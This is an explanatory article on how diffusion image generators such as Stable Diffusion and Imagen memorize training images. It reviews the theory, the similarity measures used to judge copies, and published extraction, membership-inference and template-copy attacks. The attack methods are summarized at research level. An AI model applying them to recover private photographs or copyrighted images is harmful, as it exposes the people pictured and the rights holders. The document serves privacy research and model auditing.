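# Memorization and extraction of training images from diffusion models

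## How a diffusion model can come to return a training image

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. To make a new picture, it starts with pure noise and removes it step by step until an image appears. Stable Diffusion, Google's Imagen and many other image generators from 2022 work this way. Most of their outputs match no single training image, but occasionally a model produces a near-copy of one. Researchers call that training image memorized. Recovering such a near-copy without giving the model the original image is called extraction. Some of the copied images are photographs of identifiable people, so memorization raises privacy concerns as well as copyright ones.

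Stable Diffusion's training data includes the Wikipedia portrait of Ann Graham Lotz, an American evangelist, with the caption "Living in the light with Ann Graham Lotz". The data comes from LAION, a public collection of billions of web images and their captions. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) reports that the model generated a nearly identical copy of the portrait when given the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz". The two pictures differ by 0.031 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (the maximum difference). For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

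### Training, generation and guidance

To a computer, an image x is a long list of numbers. At each training step the program draws a second list of the same length, ε, from a bell curve, and mixes the two:

z = √a·x + √(1−a)·ε

The number a sets the noise level, from a = 1, where the image is untouched, to a = 0, where only noise remains. The network receives z and the noise level and predicts the noise ε. The program squares the difference between the prediction and the true noise, and adjusts the network slightly to make that error smaller. It repeats this over the whole training set at many noise levels.

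Predicting the noise amounts to predicting the image, because rearranging the formula turns the network's noise prediction, ε̂, into a guess at the clean image, (z − √(1−a)·ε̂)/√a. To generate an image, the sampler, the program that runs the network after training, starts from a list of random numbers that don't encode any image, so the network's first guess is vague. The sampler mixes the guess with the predicted noise at a slightly lower noise level and feeds the result back into the network, often for about 50 rounds. Stable Diffusion does this on a compressed version of the image, called its latent, which a separate network turns back into pixels at the end.

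Text enters as a further input. During training it is the caption that came with the image, and in the finished model it is the prompt a user types. On its own the text steers the result rather weakly, and most systems strengthen it with a technique from Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. Their own models took a class label, such as a breed of dog, in place of text. They left out the label at random during training, so that one network learned to predict both with and without it. Text-to-image models do the same with captions. At each step of generation the sampler asks for both predictions and exaggerates the difference:

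guided = without prompt + g × (with prompt − without prompt)

At g = 1, this is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. (Ho and Salimans write the same rule with a weight w, where g = 1 + w.) Larger values make the images look better but vary less. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is g = 7.5.

### Why the training objective favours copying

Training rewards small errors on the training images and nothing else. Suppose a network had unlimited capacity and trained until it could not improve. What would it predict for a given noisy z? Any training image could have produced that z, each with a different draw of noise, and the guess with the smallest average squared error is the mean of all the candidates, weighted by how likely each is. For an image x that occurs m times in the training set, the weight is proportional to

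m × exp(−‖z − √a·x‖² / (2(1−a)))

The first factor is the number of copies of the image. The second shrinks as z moves away from where the image would lie at that noise level. In *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2023) give the equivalent formula with a separate term for every training example, and point out that a model that reached this optimum could only reproduce its training images.

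A training set of single-pixel images shows how. Suppose it contains 99 copies of the value +1 and one image with the value −1. In pure noise, where a = 0, z carries no information, so the exponential factor is the same for both values and the best guess depends only on the number of copies of each. That guess is (99 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/100 = 0.98. Now suppose the noise is lower and z is exactly −√a, where the −1 image would lie.

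| a | z | Weight of +1 relative to −1 | Best guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | any value | 99 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | −0.71 | 13.4 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | −0.84 | 0.93 | −0.04 |
| 0.9 | −0.95 | 0.0000015 | −1.00 |

At a = 0.5, the 99 copies still affect the guess more than the pixel's own value does. By a = 0.9, the guess has settled on one training image, so a sampler that follows it can only end at that image. Over many runs without a prompt, the sampler would return +1 about 99 times in 100.

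A prompt can change the outcome. If a caption occurred only with the −1 image, prompting with it removes the other 99 images from the average, so the best guess is −1 even when the input is pure noise. Repeating an image in the training data also singles it out, by giving it more weight in the average. "Ann Graham Lotz" is an example of a distinctive caption, since few pictures on the web carry that name.

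Gu and colleagues found a case of the caption effect in a trained network. Their model learned from the 50,000 training pictures of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny colour photographs, and copied none of them. When they gave each picture its own random label, which identified the picture but did not describe its content, more than 65% of the outputs were copies.

### What guidance adds

The argument so far concerns a single prediction, while Stable Diffusion combines two. Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, a paper they revised in 2026, follow both through the steps of generation. Write x* for the latent of the memorized image and μ for the mean of all the training latents. At the first step the prediction with the prompt lands near x*, as in the one-pixel example. The prediction without it knows nothing yet and lands near μ. Guidance then produces

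μ + g(x* − μ)

Take one coordinate of the latent, with μ = 0.2 and x* = 0.6. At g = 7.5 the guided guess is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 3.2. That overshoots the memorized value by a wide margin, though in the right direction. (These are latent values, so 3.2 does not mean a pixel brighter than white.)

The sampler blends only part of this guess into the noisy latent, but the latent then contains more of x* than it would after a step without the prompt. Both predictions at the next step start from this latent, so the prompt also influences the prediction that never receives the text. Kim and colleagues derive the size of this effect. The prompt shifts the next latent by g times the gap between the two predictions, times a coefficient set by the sampler. How far the prediction without the prompt then moves depends on how sensitive it is to a change in that direction.

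At the last step the guided guess is the output, so when the prediction with the prompt has reached x*, the output matches x* only if the prediction without the prompt has reached it too. If both have, their difference is zero and the coordinate comes out as 0.6 + 7.5 × 0 = 0.6. If the prediction without the prompt has only reached 0.5, the coordinate comes out as 0.5 + 7.5 × 0.1 = 1.25, which is a poor copy.

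The proof needs some strong assumptions. Kim and colleagues assume that both predictions minimize the error, that their size stays within a fixed bound, and that the network's error on this particular caption and image is very low at the highest noise level. The first-step result also holds only in the limit as a goes to 0, where the starting noise retains no trace of an image. The bound on the probability of missing the target contains the factor (1−a)/a, which is 99 at a = 0.01 and keeps growing as a shrinks, so the error has to fall faster than a does. Because the proof assumes low error on the pair, it cannot explain why a network reaches low error for one portrait and not for another.

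Experiments fit the account reasonably well. Kim and colleagues used Stable Diffusion 1.4, with g = 7.5, to generate 20 images for each of 446 prompts from a list Ryan Webster published in 2023. For 135 prompts, at least one output was close enough to the paired training image to count as a copy. For these prompts, the first prediction was closer to the training image than for the other 311, and the first guided prediction was closer to μ + g(x* − μ). The prediction without the prompt began close to the mean and moved away from it later. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Realistic Vision behaved in much the same way. Kim and colleagues have not extended the analysis to flow-based generators, a newer family that also turns noise into images gradually.

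### Why most outputs are not copies

A network that reached the optimum would return only training images. Real networks don't, partly because their training sets are large relative to the networks. Gu and colleagues trained the same kind of model on smaller and smaller subsets of CIFAR-10. With 20,000 or 10,000 images, almost none of the outputs were copies, but with 5,000 copies became noticeable. With 1,000 images and training ten times as long as usual, more than 90% of the outputs were copies. Wider networks could copy larger sets. The widest network tested still copied at a rate of about 90% when trained on about 5,000 images, while the standard width could do so only up to about 1,000.

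Whether a model copies its training images also depends on how long it is trained. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained networks on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of faces, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale, and checked the output as training went on. They counted an output as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest. Good images appeared after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many photographs were in the set. Copies appeared later, after roughly 300 steps for every photograph in the set.

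For n = 1,024, this rule puts the onset of copying at about 307,000 steps. That is consistent with the samples, in which Bonnaire and colleagues found no copies at 190,000 steps and 47.2% at 1.62 million. For 32,768 photographs, the rule gives nearly ten million steps. With around 330 photographs, copying begins at about the same time as the network starts to produce good images, and with fewer, a network of this kind starts to copy first. Both times come earlier in wider networks, roughly in inverse proportion to the width. If the training set is large enough relative to the network, the network lacks the capacity to store it and should not copy however long training lasts.

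Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delay copying in proportion to their size, even when each network trains on all its photographs at every step, so that after a given number of steps every photograph has been used equally often whatever the size of the set. A likelier explanation for the delay than less frequent repetition is that networks learn smooth functions first. At low noise, the error-minimizing guess jumps abruptly from one training image to another as z changes, and a network needs long training to fit those jumps. Until then it fits a smooth approximation, which generates new faces.

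The figure of 300 steps is specific to this network and training method and can't be applied to Stable Diffusion. With Adam, the optimizer that most diffusion models use, the same two phases appeared on synthetic data after far fewer steps. Bonnaire and colleagues also used face images without captions and added no duplicates. Their result explains why a model trained on a large collection does not reproduce all of it, but it does not rule out the model reproducing single images that are repeated often enough or have a distinctive caption.

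### Two measures of a copy

How often a model copies depends on what counts as a copy, and there is no agreed definition. *SolidMark* (2025) notes that there is no precise mathematical definition of either pixel-level copying or the looser kind, where an object or person from a training image appears in a new one. In practice, researchers choose a similarity measure, usually one of two, and a threshold.

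Pixel distance is the simpler. For two images with d pixel values each, take the difference at every position, square it, average over all d positions and take the square root:

distance = √(Σ(aᵢ − bᵢ)² / d)

Here aᵢ and bᵢ are the values of the two images at position i, scaled to run from 0 to 1. Because the measure compares values at the same position, a mirrored or shifted copy can score as badly as an unrelated picture. The measure can also make different images seem close. Nasr and colleagues found many Stable Diffusion outputs that seemed close only because they shared a grey background. On CIFAR-10, even a threshold of 0.05 returned almost nothing but blue skies and green landscapes. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image but was not a copy, since many other skies were about as near. A real copy was 0.07 from its original, while almost every other training image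 was more than 0.2 away. Experiments on small images, including those of Gu and Bonnaire, therefore compare the distance to the nearest training image with the distance to the next nearest instead of relying on a fixed cutoff.

The SSCD score comes from content moderation. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022), Pizzi, Roy and colleagues wanted to recognize a banned picture after someone had cropped it or pasted text over it. Their network condenses each image to 512 numbers. They trained it on altered versions of the same picture, including flipped, blurred, recoloured and cropped ones, to give those versions similar numbers and other pictures dissimilar ones. The score is the cosine similarity of two images' lists of numbers, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Researchers commonly treat a score above 0.5 as a likely copy, although *Classifier-Free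 Guidance inside the Attraction Basin May Cause Memorization* (2024) warns of false positives. *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2024) uses a stricter threshold of 0.7, as do Kim and colleagues.

Pizzi and colleagues report that the SSCD score is imprecise on images that consist only of text. It may treat two different photographs of the same landmark as copies, and it can miss a copied fragment that fills only a small part of a collage. *MONET* (2026), which describes using SSCD to remove duplicates from a large image dataset, shows distinct pictures that scored as duplicates because they shared a layout. SSCD can also miss template copies, which are generated images that match a training image except in one region that varies, such as a carpet that changes colour. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts* (2025) reports that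 if the varying region is large, it can dominate the comparison and hide the copied part, with both SSCD and pixel distance. The search in that paper therefore resorted to visual inspection.

A model that can make new, recognizable pictures of a particular person may still harm that person's privacy, as Nasr and colleagues acknowledge, but neither distance from the training images nor SSCD would detect this. Given the prompt "A Photograph of Barack Obama", Stable Diffusion produced an entirely recognizable portrait. Nasr and colleagues did not count it as memorized because even the four nearest training images were more than 0.3 away. It is also not a copy in the sense SSCD was designed to detect, which requires both pictures to come from the same original image.

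## Carlini and colleagues extract photographs from Stable Diffusion and Imagen

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, mostly at Google and DeepMind, found the near-copy of Ann Graham Lotz's portrait while testing whether someone who can use a model, but has never seen its training images, can recover any of them. They posted a preprint in January 2023 and published the final version that August at the USENIX Security Symposium, a computer security conference. Carlini, Jamie Hayes and Milad Nasr contributed equally, but other papers usually call the work "Carlini et al." because Carlini's name comes first.

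### Extraction and eidetic memorization

By their definition, an image x is extractable from a model f if some efficient algorithm A, which does not receive x, can produce an image x̂ = A(f) such that

distance(x, x̂) ≤ δ

The definition uses pixel distance, with the threshold δ set at 0.15 for Stable Diffusion. A may use the caption but does not receive x. If A received x, almost any picture would count as extracted, because a diffusion model can return a picture when it starts from a lightly noised version of it.

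Under their second definition, an image is "eidetic" memorized (the word refers to photographic memory) with parameter k if it is extractable and at most k training images, including the image itself, lie within distance δ of it. When k = 1, the training set has no near-duplicate of the image. A small k is more worrying for privacy because a private photograph may have reached the web only once, whereas a logo that appears on thousands of web pages is not secret.

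### The search through Stable Diffusion

Carlini and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, an 890-million-parameter model trained on 160 million images. They limited themselves to what an ordinary user can do, entering any prompt and viewing the result without choosing the starting noise.

Trying every caption would have taken too much computation, so Carlini and colleagues began with the images they thought most likely to be memorized, those with many near-duplicates. Comparing every pair of the 160 million images pixel by pixel was infeasible, because a 512-by-512 colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. They instead used CLIP, a network that condenses an image to 512 numbers, and treated two images as near-duplicates if their CLIP numbers were very similar. They then took the captions of the 350,000 most-duplicated images and generated 500 pictures from each, 175 million in all. To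 save time, they ran the sampler with fewer, larger steps, which made it about ten times faster but made the pictures somewhat worse.

Carlini and colleagues next had to find the copies without looking at the training images. Normally, different starting noise leads to different pictures. The prompt "a dog on a beach" leaves the breed, the beach and the camera angle open, and the noise determines them. But if a caption singles out one training image, the network predicts that image whatever the noise, as in the one-pixel example, and the outputs are nearly the same. The researchers therefore flagged a caption when at least 10 of its 500 outputs formed a clique, a group in which every picture is nearly identical to every other. They chose 10 by hand to limit false alarms. A single matching pair would be weaker evidence, since 500 pictures make 124,750 pairs and one could match by chance.

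Ordinary pixel distance worked badly at this step because of the shared grey backgrounds. Suppose two product photographs have the same plain background and differ only in one sixteenth of the frame, by 0.4 at every pixel there. The distance over the whole picture is √(0.4²/16) = 0.1, which looks like a match. Nasr and colleagues instead cut each picture into 16 tiles, 128 pixels on a side, and used the distance between the worst-matching pair of tiles, which is 0.4 in this example. This search will tend to miss template copies, because a carpet that changes colour from run to run makes the tiles containing it match badly.

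### What the search found

They ranked the flagged pictures by how closely the members of each clique agreed, then compared them with the real training images. Of these, 94 were within a pixel distance of 0.15, and all 94 also looked like near-copies. They also inspected the 1,000 highest-ranked pictures by hand and found 13 more near-copies with distances above 0.15, for a total of 107.

The preprint gives the same 94 and 13 but a total of 109, which the USENIX version corrects to 107. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (Sharma and Martiniani, 2026) still repeats the wrong total. Some papers give the number as 50, which is how many memorized images the ranking can identify with no false alarms. With a cutoff loose enough to catch all the memorized images, more than half of the flagged pictures were still real copies.

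A recognizable person was the main subject of 58% of the extracted images. Products for sale made up 17%, logos and posters 14%, and other art and graphics the rest. Carlini and colleagues found an explicit restrictive copyright notice for 35%. Another 61% had no notice, though the host website's copyright terms may apply. Several carried a Creative Commons licence that requires anyone reusing the image to credit its creator, but Stable Diffusion may reproduce the image without the credit.

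For each extracted image, Carlini and colleagues also counted the training images within a pixel distance of 0.1. Most had at least 100, which is still less than one in a million of the training set. This is weaker evidence about the effect of duplication than it seems, because they tried only captions from the most-duplicated images. An image with two or three copies therefore had almost no chance of turning up, as they warn themselves. Measuring the effect would require the same number of attempts on rarely repeated images. The search does show that repetition alone is not enough to make a model reproduce an image, because well over 99% of these captions led to no copy that the search could detect.

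### Imagen and the outliers

Imagen is a 2-billion-parameter text-to-image model from Google that was not open to the public. Carlini and colleagues ran the same procedure on it with the captions of its 1,000 most-duplicated training images, and identified 23 of those images as memorized. They call this rate significantly higher than Stable Diffusion's.

That comparison is not valid, because Stable Diffusion's list of 350,000 captions includes images with far fewer copies than those in Imagen's list of 1,000. If all 107 of Stable Diffusion's memorized images came from its own top 1,000 captions, its rate on those captions would be 10.7%, more than four times Imagen's, but if only a few did, its rate would be lower than Imagen's. The paper does not report how many came from the top 1,000.

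A second test comes closer to a fair comparison. Carlini and colleagues looked for memorized images that had no duplicates, starting from outliers on the theory that a network has to store unusual images individually. They scored every training image by its average CLIP distance to its 1,000 nearest neighbours. They recovered 3 of the 500 most unusual images from Imagen, all unique in the training set, but none from Stable Diffusion, even after trying the 10,000 most unusual.

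Here the selection rule was the same for both models. At Imagen's rate of 0.6%, the attack would have extracted about 60 of the 10,000 images tried on Stable Diffusion. But most of those 10,000 were less extreme than Imagen's 500. Among the 500 most extreme images for each model, the attack extracted three from Imagen and none from Stable Diffusion. If the two models copied such images equally often, there would still be a one-in-eight chance that all three came from Imagen. Imagen therefore probably memorizes more, but the evidence is thin. Nasr and colleagues attribute the difference to Imagen's larger network, longer training and smaller training set. This is consistent with the experiments on small models, but because the two systems differ in all three respects, comparing them cannot show which one matters.

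Stable Diffusion's training images were already public, but LAION also contains medical photographs of patients that someone had released by mistake, so an image could be public and still be wrong to print. When printing pictures of people, Carlini and colleagues therefore included only public figures who had knowingly put their pictures online. They showed none of the images from Imagen, because part of its training data is not public. They also sent the paper to the makers of the large models before releasing it.

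### A thousand images from small models

In their abstract, Carlini and colleagues report extracting "over a thousand training examples". Nearly all of these came from small models that they trained themselves on CIFAR-10. They trained 16 models, each on a random half of the 50,000 pictures, and generated 65,536 images from each, just over a million in total. These models take no text prompt, so the team had no captions to try and compared every output directly with the training set. They describe this as a check on what the models can memorize, not as a realistic attack.

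Carlini and colleagues divided each generated image's distance to the nearest training image by half its average distance to the 50 nearest, so that they wouldn't count generic images, such as blue skies, as copies. A copy at a distance of 0.07 whose neighbours average 0.2 scores 0.07/0.1 = 0.7, while a sky at 0.06 whose neighbours are all about that close scores 2. By this measure they recovered 1,280 different pictures, or 2.5% of the training set.

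That total pools 16 models. A comparison with generative adversarial networks (GANs), an older kind of image generator, is a better guide to single models. A GAN trains two networks against each other, one to make images from noise and the other to distinguish them from real ones. The first network is never given the training images and learns only from the second one's output, whereas a diffusion model is trained directly to restore the images. Nasr and colleagues took seven ready-made CIFAR-10 models and generated about a million images from each. FID in the table is a standard score of image quality, and lower is better.

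| Model | Kind | Training images recovered | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI-DDPM | diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |

Carlini and colleagues extracted twice as many images from the diffusion model as from the best GAN, which matched it in quality. They also conclude that better models tend to memorize more, but their table supports that only loosely, since DiffBigGAN has the second-best quality among the GANs and the second-lowest count of extracted images. The two kinds of model also tend to memorize the same images. The team extracted 1,280 images from their own diffusion models and 361 from a StyleGAN they trained, and 244 images appeared in both sets, compared with about 10 expected by chance.

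### Telling whether an image was in the training set

Extraction is the most demanding test of what a model retains. Membership inference is a less demanding test, which involves deciding whether a model trained on a given image. The basic evidence is low prediction error, because a network predicts the noise added to an image more accurately if it trained on that image. But some images are easy for any network, so a low error is weak evidence by itself.

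Nasr and colleagues used a method that corrects for this. They trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, so that each picture was in the training data of some models but not others. For each picture, they fitted one bell curve to the errors of the models trained on it and another to the errors of the rest. They then judged whether a new model had trained on the picture by which curve its error fit better. The noise level makes a large difference, because every image is easy to denoise when there is very little noise and hard when there is a lot. At the best level, the test recognized 71% of the training images and wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The researchers could extract only 2.5% of the training images, which suggests that extraction misses most of what a small model reveals about its training data.

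Large models are harder to test in this way. Kowalczuk, Dubiński and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Attacks on Image AutoRegressive Models*, applied a newer test to diffusion models trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, and recognized at most 6.38% of the training images at the same rate of false alarms. They mainly studied image autoregressive models, which produce a picture piece by piece, much as a chatbot produces text. For VAR-d30, the most vulnerable of these, they recognized 94.57% of the training images. The two figures come from different tests, each tailored to its kind of model, but a single simple test applied to both kinds also found the autoregressive models more vulnerable.

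Kowalczuk and colleagues also recovered 698 training images from VAR-d30, 36 from RAR-XXL and 5 from MAR-H, which has a small diffusion model built in. These numbers are not comparable to the 107 from Stable Diffusion because the procedure was not extraction in the sense defined above. It used the full training images to pick promising candidates, then gave the model the first part of each one to complete.

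### Stronger attacks

The numbers of images extracted in 2023 also depend on the method. Carlini and colleagues generated images in the ordinary way, then filtered them for likely copies of training images. Webster (2023), in *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, matched their results with several orders of magnitude less computation. Later attacks steer the model towards training images during sampling.

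Mei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MGE*, use membership inference to steer image generation. At selected steps, their program scores the network's current estimate of the clean image for signs that it was in the training data, then adjusts the sampler to improve the score. From one CIFAR-10 model they recovered 141 images in 131,072 attempts, compared with 55 from generating and sifting. From Stable Diffusion 1.5 they recovered 27 in 250,000 attempts, compared with 7. The results depend heavily on the quality of the membership test, and with two weaker tests the CIFAR-10 count fell to 70 and 33. The 107 images are therefore best read as a minimum.

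Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIDE*, also extracted training images from models that take no prompt, which many researchers had assumed to be safe. Their method sorts a model's own outputs into groups of similar pictures and uses the groups as substitute labels to steer the model. This agrees with an experiment in which Gu and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 pictures random labels and found that a label can encourage copying even if it describes nothing.

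Sharma and Martiniani extracted memorized images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using captions or labels. They added noise to a picture, had the model remove it, fed the result back in, and repeated this up to 10,000 times. The picture usually kept changing, but sometimes it settled on one scene for thousands of rounds, and a reverse image search then found the same scene on the web. These scenes were mainly logos, product photographs and furnished rooms from online shops. In a separate experiment, they used the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" to produce her portrait and then removed the prompt. The portrait was still there 1,000 rounds later in four of five trials. The attack requires control over the sampler, which ordinary image services don't give users. Sharma and Martiniani have not estimated what share of the memorized images it finds.

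Fine-tuned models are probably more vulnerable to extraction. People often train Stable Diffusion further on a handful of pictures of one object or in one style, then post the resulting model online. In *Leveraging Model Guidance to Extract Training Data from Personalized Diffusion Models*, Wu, Zhang and Wu (2025) amplify the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' predictions, much as guidance amplifies the difference between predictions made with and without a prompt. They report recovering about 20% of the fine-tuning images in most cases. The figure varies a lot with the SSCD score required for a match and with the fine-tuning method, such as DreamBooth, which adjusts most of the network, or LoRA, which trains only small added layers.

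| Fine-tuning images | Method | Recovered, SSCD above 0.6 | Recovered, SSCD above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paintings, 10 per artist | DreamBooth | 22% | 6% |
| Paintings, 10 per artist | LoRA | 5% | 1% |
| Photographs, 4 to 6 per object | DreamBooth | 45% | 25% |
| Photographs, 4 to 6 per object | LoRA | 18% | 4% |
| Models found on Hugging Face | DreamBooth | 38% | 13% |
| Models found on Hugging Face | LoRA | 11% | 2% |

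The last two rows cover ten models that other people had published on Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. By default the attack assumes the attacker knows the captions, though Wu and colleagues could partly recover these from the fine-tuned network.

### Whether so few copies matter

Finding 107 images among 175 million outputs largely supports the view that Stable Diffusion 1.4 rarely returns near-exact copies. Carlini and colleagues chose the captions that seemed most likely to work, which an outsider would not normally have, and nearly all of them yielded no extracted images. The ratio is misleading, though, because it compares distinct images with total outputs. Every flagged caption produced nearly the same picture at least 10 times in 500, so anyone who typed one of the memorized captions would get the copy at least once in 50 tries on average.

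Carlini and colleagues reply that they meant to measure the worst case. The USENIX version is more modest here than the preprint. It adds that they mainly aimed to show that memorization happens, not to design a practical attack, and that the method is useful for auditing a model even if no attacker would use it. It also notes that captions can sometimes be guessed, since annotated medical images may all follow one format. Lotz's name was enough without the rest of the caption. Newer attacks that need no captions further weaken this part of the objection, but they require access to the model itself.

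Nasr and colleagues also warn that a model trained on private data, such as medical images, would probably leak that kind of data. The Stable Diffusion results are weak evidence for this, because the extracted images were already public and mostly repeated many times, and none of the 10,000 outliers were extracted. The three unique images extracted from Imagen and the 2.5% of CIFAR-10 are better evidence. A hospital's collection would contain few duplicates, but it would also be far smaller than LAION, and diffusion models copy most when their training sets are small.

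## Somepalli and colleagues look for copies in ordinary output

Carlini and colleagues picked the captions most likely to lead to a copy, so their results are a poor guide to how often people get copied content without looking for it. Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, had studied that question a few weeks earlier.

They also defined copying more broadly, counting a generated image as replication if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that looks identical in a training image. They disregarded small differences like those deliberately introduced during training, such as flips and crops. A new scene with a copied sofa counts as replication, even if its pixel distance from the original photograph is large.

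This definition is hard to turn into a score, because most copy detectors condense a whole picture into one list of numbers. Suppose a generated picture combines a car from one photograph with a tree from another. If its list is very close to the lists of both photographs, the photographs' lists must also be close to each other, even if the photographs have nothing in common. Somepalli and colleagues therefore tried splitting each list into chunks and keeping only the best match between chunks. This worked best on average across ten test datasets, but for Stable Diffusion they used the ordinary SSCD score, which is much faster to compute for millions of images.

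### From 300 faces to Stable Diffusion

They began with small models that take no prompt, training one on 300 photographs of celebrities and another on 3,000. For the full set of 30,000, they used a ready-made model. Each model generated 10,000 faces. As a baseline, they measured how closely photographs in the training set resembled one another.

Most outputs of the model trained on 300 photographs were extremely close to a training image. The model trained on 3,000 photographs also produced blatant copies, but only occasionally. Outputs of the model trained on the full set were no closer to the training photographs than those photographs were to each other. The team found similar faces in these outputs but no copies. Models trained on flower photographs showed the same trend.

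They also found no significant copying in a ready-made model trained on ImageNet, after generating 1,000 pictures for each of 100 classes. The closest matches were in classes such as theatre curtains and bananas, where the training photographs look alike.

Stable Diffusion 1.4 copied some training images even though it was trained on about two billion. Somepalli and colleagues drew 9,000 random images from a 12-million-image part of LAION used in the model's final rounds of training. They used each image's caption as a prompt, generated one picture from it, and searched the 12 million images for the nearest match. About 170 outputs, or 1.88%, had an SSCD score above 0.5.

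None of the outputs matched the image whose caption was the prompt. For example, the caption "Hill Country Castle by R Del Angel" produced a near-copy of a product picture for a portrait of the golfer Ben Hogan. The object and background were the same, but the painting was different.

Some copies depended on a short phrase. When a prompt described a picture and ended with "Canvas Wall Art Print", about 20% of the outputs contained the same sofa from LAION. Somepalli and colleagues also asked for Hokusai's *Great Wave off Kanagawa*, then removed words from the prompt until little more than "painting" and "wave" remained. The outputs still had a wave shaped like Hokusai's.

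### What real users get

Captions from the training data are not typical prompts, so the same group repeated the test with users' prompts. In *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) ran Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 100,000 random prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts from Stable Diffusion users. About 1,200 outputs scored above 0.5.

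| | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 |
| Prompts | 9,000 LAION captions | 100,000 user prompts |
| Images searched | 12 million | about 400 million |
| Share of the training data searched | under 0.6% | about 40% |
| Outputs scoring above 0.5 | 1.88% | 1.2% |

Some of the user prompts named the subject of the copied picture, such as the actor Jake Gyllenhaal. Others did not. For example, a request for a "flower made of fire" on a black background returned a close match to a picture of orchids.

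The lower rate in 2023 does not show that the newer model copies less, because the prompts and the search changed too. LAION captions probably raised the 2022 figure, because they often contain phrases closely tied to particular images. The choice of images from the final rounds of training probably raised it too, because many of those images occur repeatedly in the data. False positives push both rates up. In the 2023 test they included cartoons, pictures with simple textures, and pictures that shared only a style with their supposed source. A search through 400 million images is also more likely to find an accidental match than a search through 12 million.

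Other biases lower the measured rate. Neither search covered the whole training set. Stable Diffusion 1.4 could reproduce Munch's *The Scream*, for instance, but the painting was in a part of LAION that the 2022 search left out. SSCD, which scores whole pictures, can also miss a copied object in an otherwise new scene. Somepalli and colleagues think 1.2% is likely an underestimate. They may be right, but they don't report how many of the 1,200 matches were false, so the true rate could be lower.

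### Copies from the names of products

The sofa probably comes from a stock photograph that a print-on-demand shop reused. These shops sell any design on a T-shirt, rug or wall print, and their software pastes each new design into the same photograph. The web therefore contains many pictures that are identical except for the design, with captions that share the product's name. *Reconstructing Template-Memorized Images from Natural Prompts*, by Sol Yarkoni, Mahmood Sharif and Roi Livni, describes an attack on Stable Diffusion 1.4 that relies on this repetition and needs no training captions.

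Yarkoni and colleagues collected 108 product phrases, such as "unisex t-shirts", from old snapshots of shopping sites. They combined each with a simple description, such as "Floral", "Galaxy" or "blue", and generated 11,400 pictures. Software then masked the part of the picture where the design would go and looked for outputs that matched everywhere else. The researchers also searched by eye, and traced many of the originals with Google's image search. They found that 43 of the 108 phrases produced at least one template copy, and identified 67 different templates.

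Some of the templates included real people. The prompt "blue Unisex T-Shirt" did not specify a person, but it produced the face of someone who had modelled for a shop. One of the people whose faces the researchers recovered had already been identified in a 2018 *GQ* article. People who modelled T-shirts for a shop may not have agreed to appear in an image generator's output.

The attack does not measure how often users encounter such copies, because its phrases came from the kind of site that seemed most likely to cause them. But Yarkoni and colleagues found one such prompt from a user, "Walter White wall mural", in DiffusionDB. The picture it produced had elements of a shop's photograph of a mural with oranges on a white background. Walter White is a television character, so the user presumably didn't want anything like that.

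### Whether repeated images are to blame

The counts in *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* seem at first to contradict the obvious explanation for this copying, which is repetition in the training data. Carlini and colleagues found that most of the images they extracted had at least 100 near-duplicates.

| Images from the 12-million-image set | Average number of copies |
|---|---|
| Random images | 11.6 |
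| Nearest matches to generated images | 3.1 |
| Nearest matches scoring above 0.5 | 34.1 |

The nearest matches are repeated less than random images on average. This can be true even if repetition causes copying, mainly because every output has a nearest match, whether or not it is a copy. More than 98% of these matches scored 0.5 or less, so their average mostly reflects images that the model did not copy. The likely copies had 34.1 duplicates on average, about three times as many as random images.

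The average for all matches may be as low as 3.1 because of how the images were drawn. Suppose a collection has 900 pictures that occur once and one that occurs 100 times. A file drawn at random has a one-in-ten chance of being the repeated picture, so the average number of copies is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100 = 10.9. The average over the 901 distinct pictures is only 1.1. A search for the nearest match selects by resemblance, so it should favour repeated pictures much less than a random draw does. If so, 3.1 is a fairer baseline than 11.6, and the link between repetition and copying is stronger than it looks. However, at a rate of 1.88%, 1,000 outputs would include only about 19 close matches, and a few heavily repeated pictures could account for much of the average number of copies among them.

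Somepalli and colleagues point out that repetition can only matter if some images are repeated more than others. If every image occurs ten times instead of once, a program that draws images at random still draws each one equally often, so a run of the same length has the same effect. In the formula for the error-minimizing guess, the number of copies, m, is ten times larger for every image, so the relative weights stay the same. A program that makes a fixed number of passes through the files would take ten times as many steps, but any extra copying would come from the longer training.

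### Captions as keys

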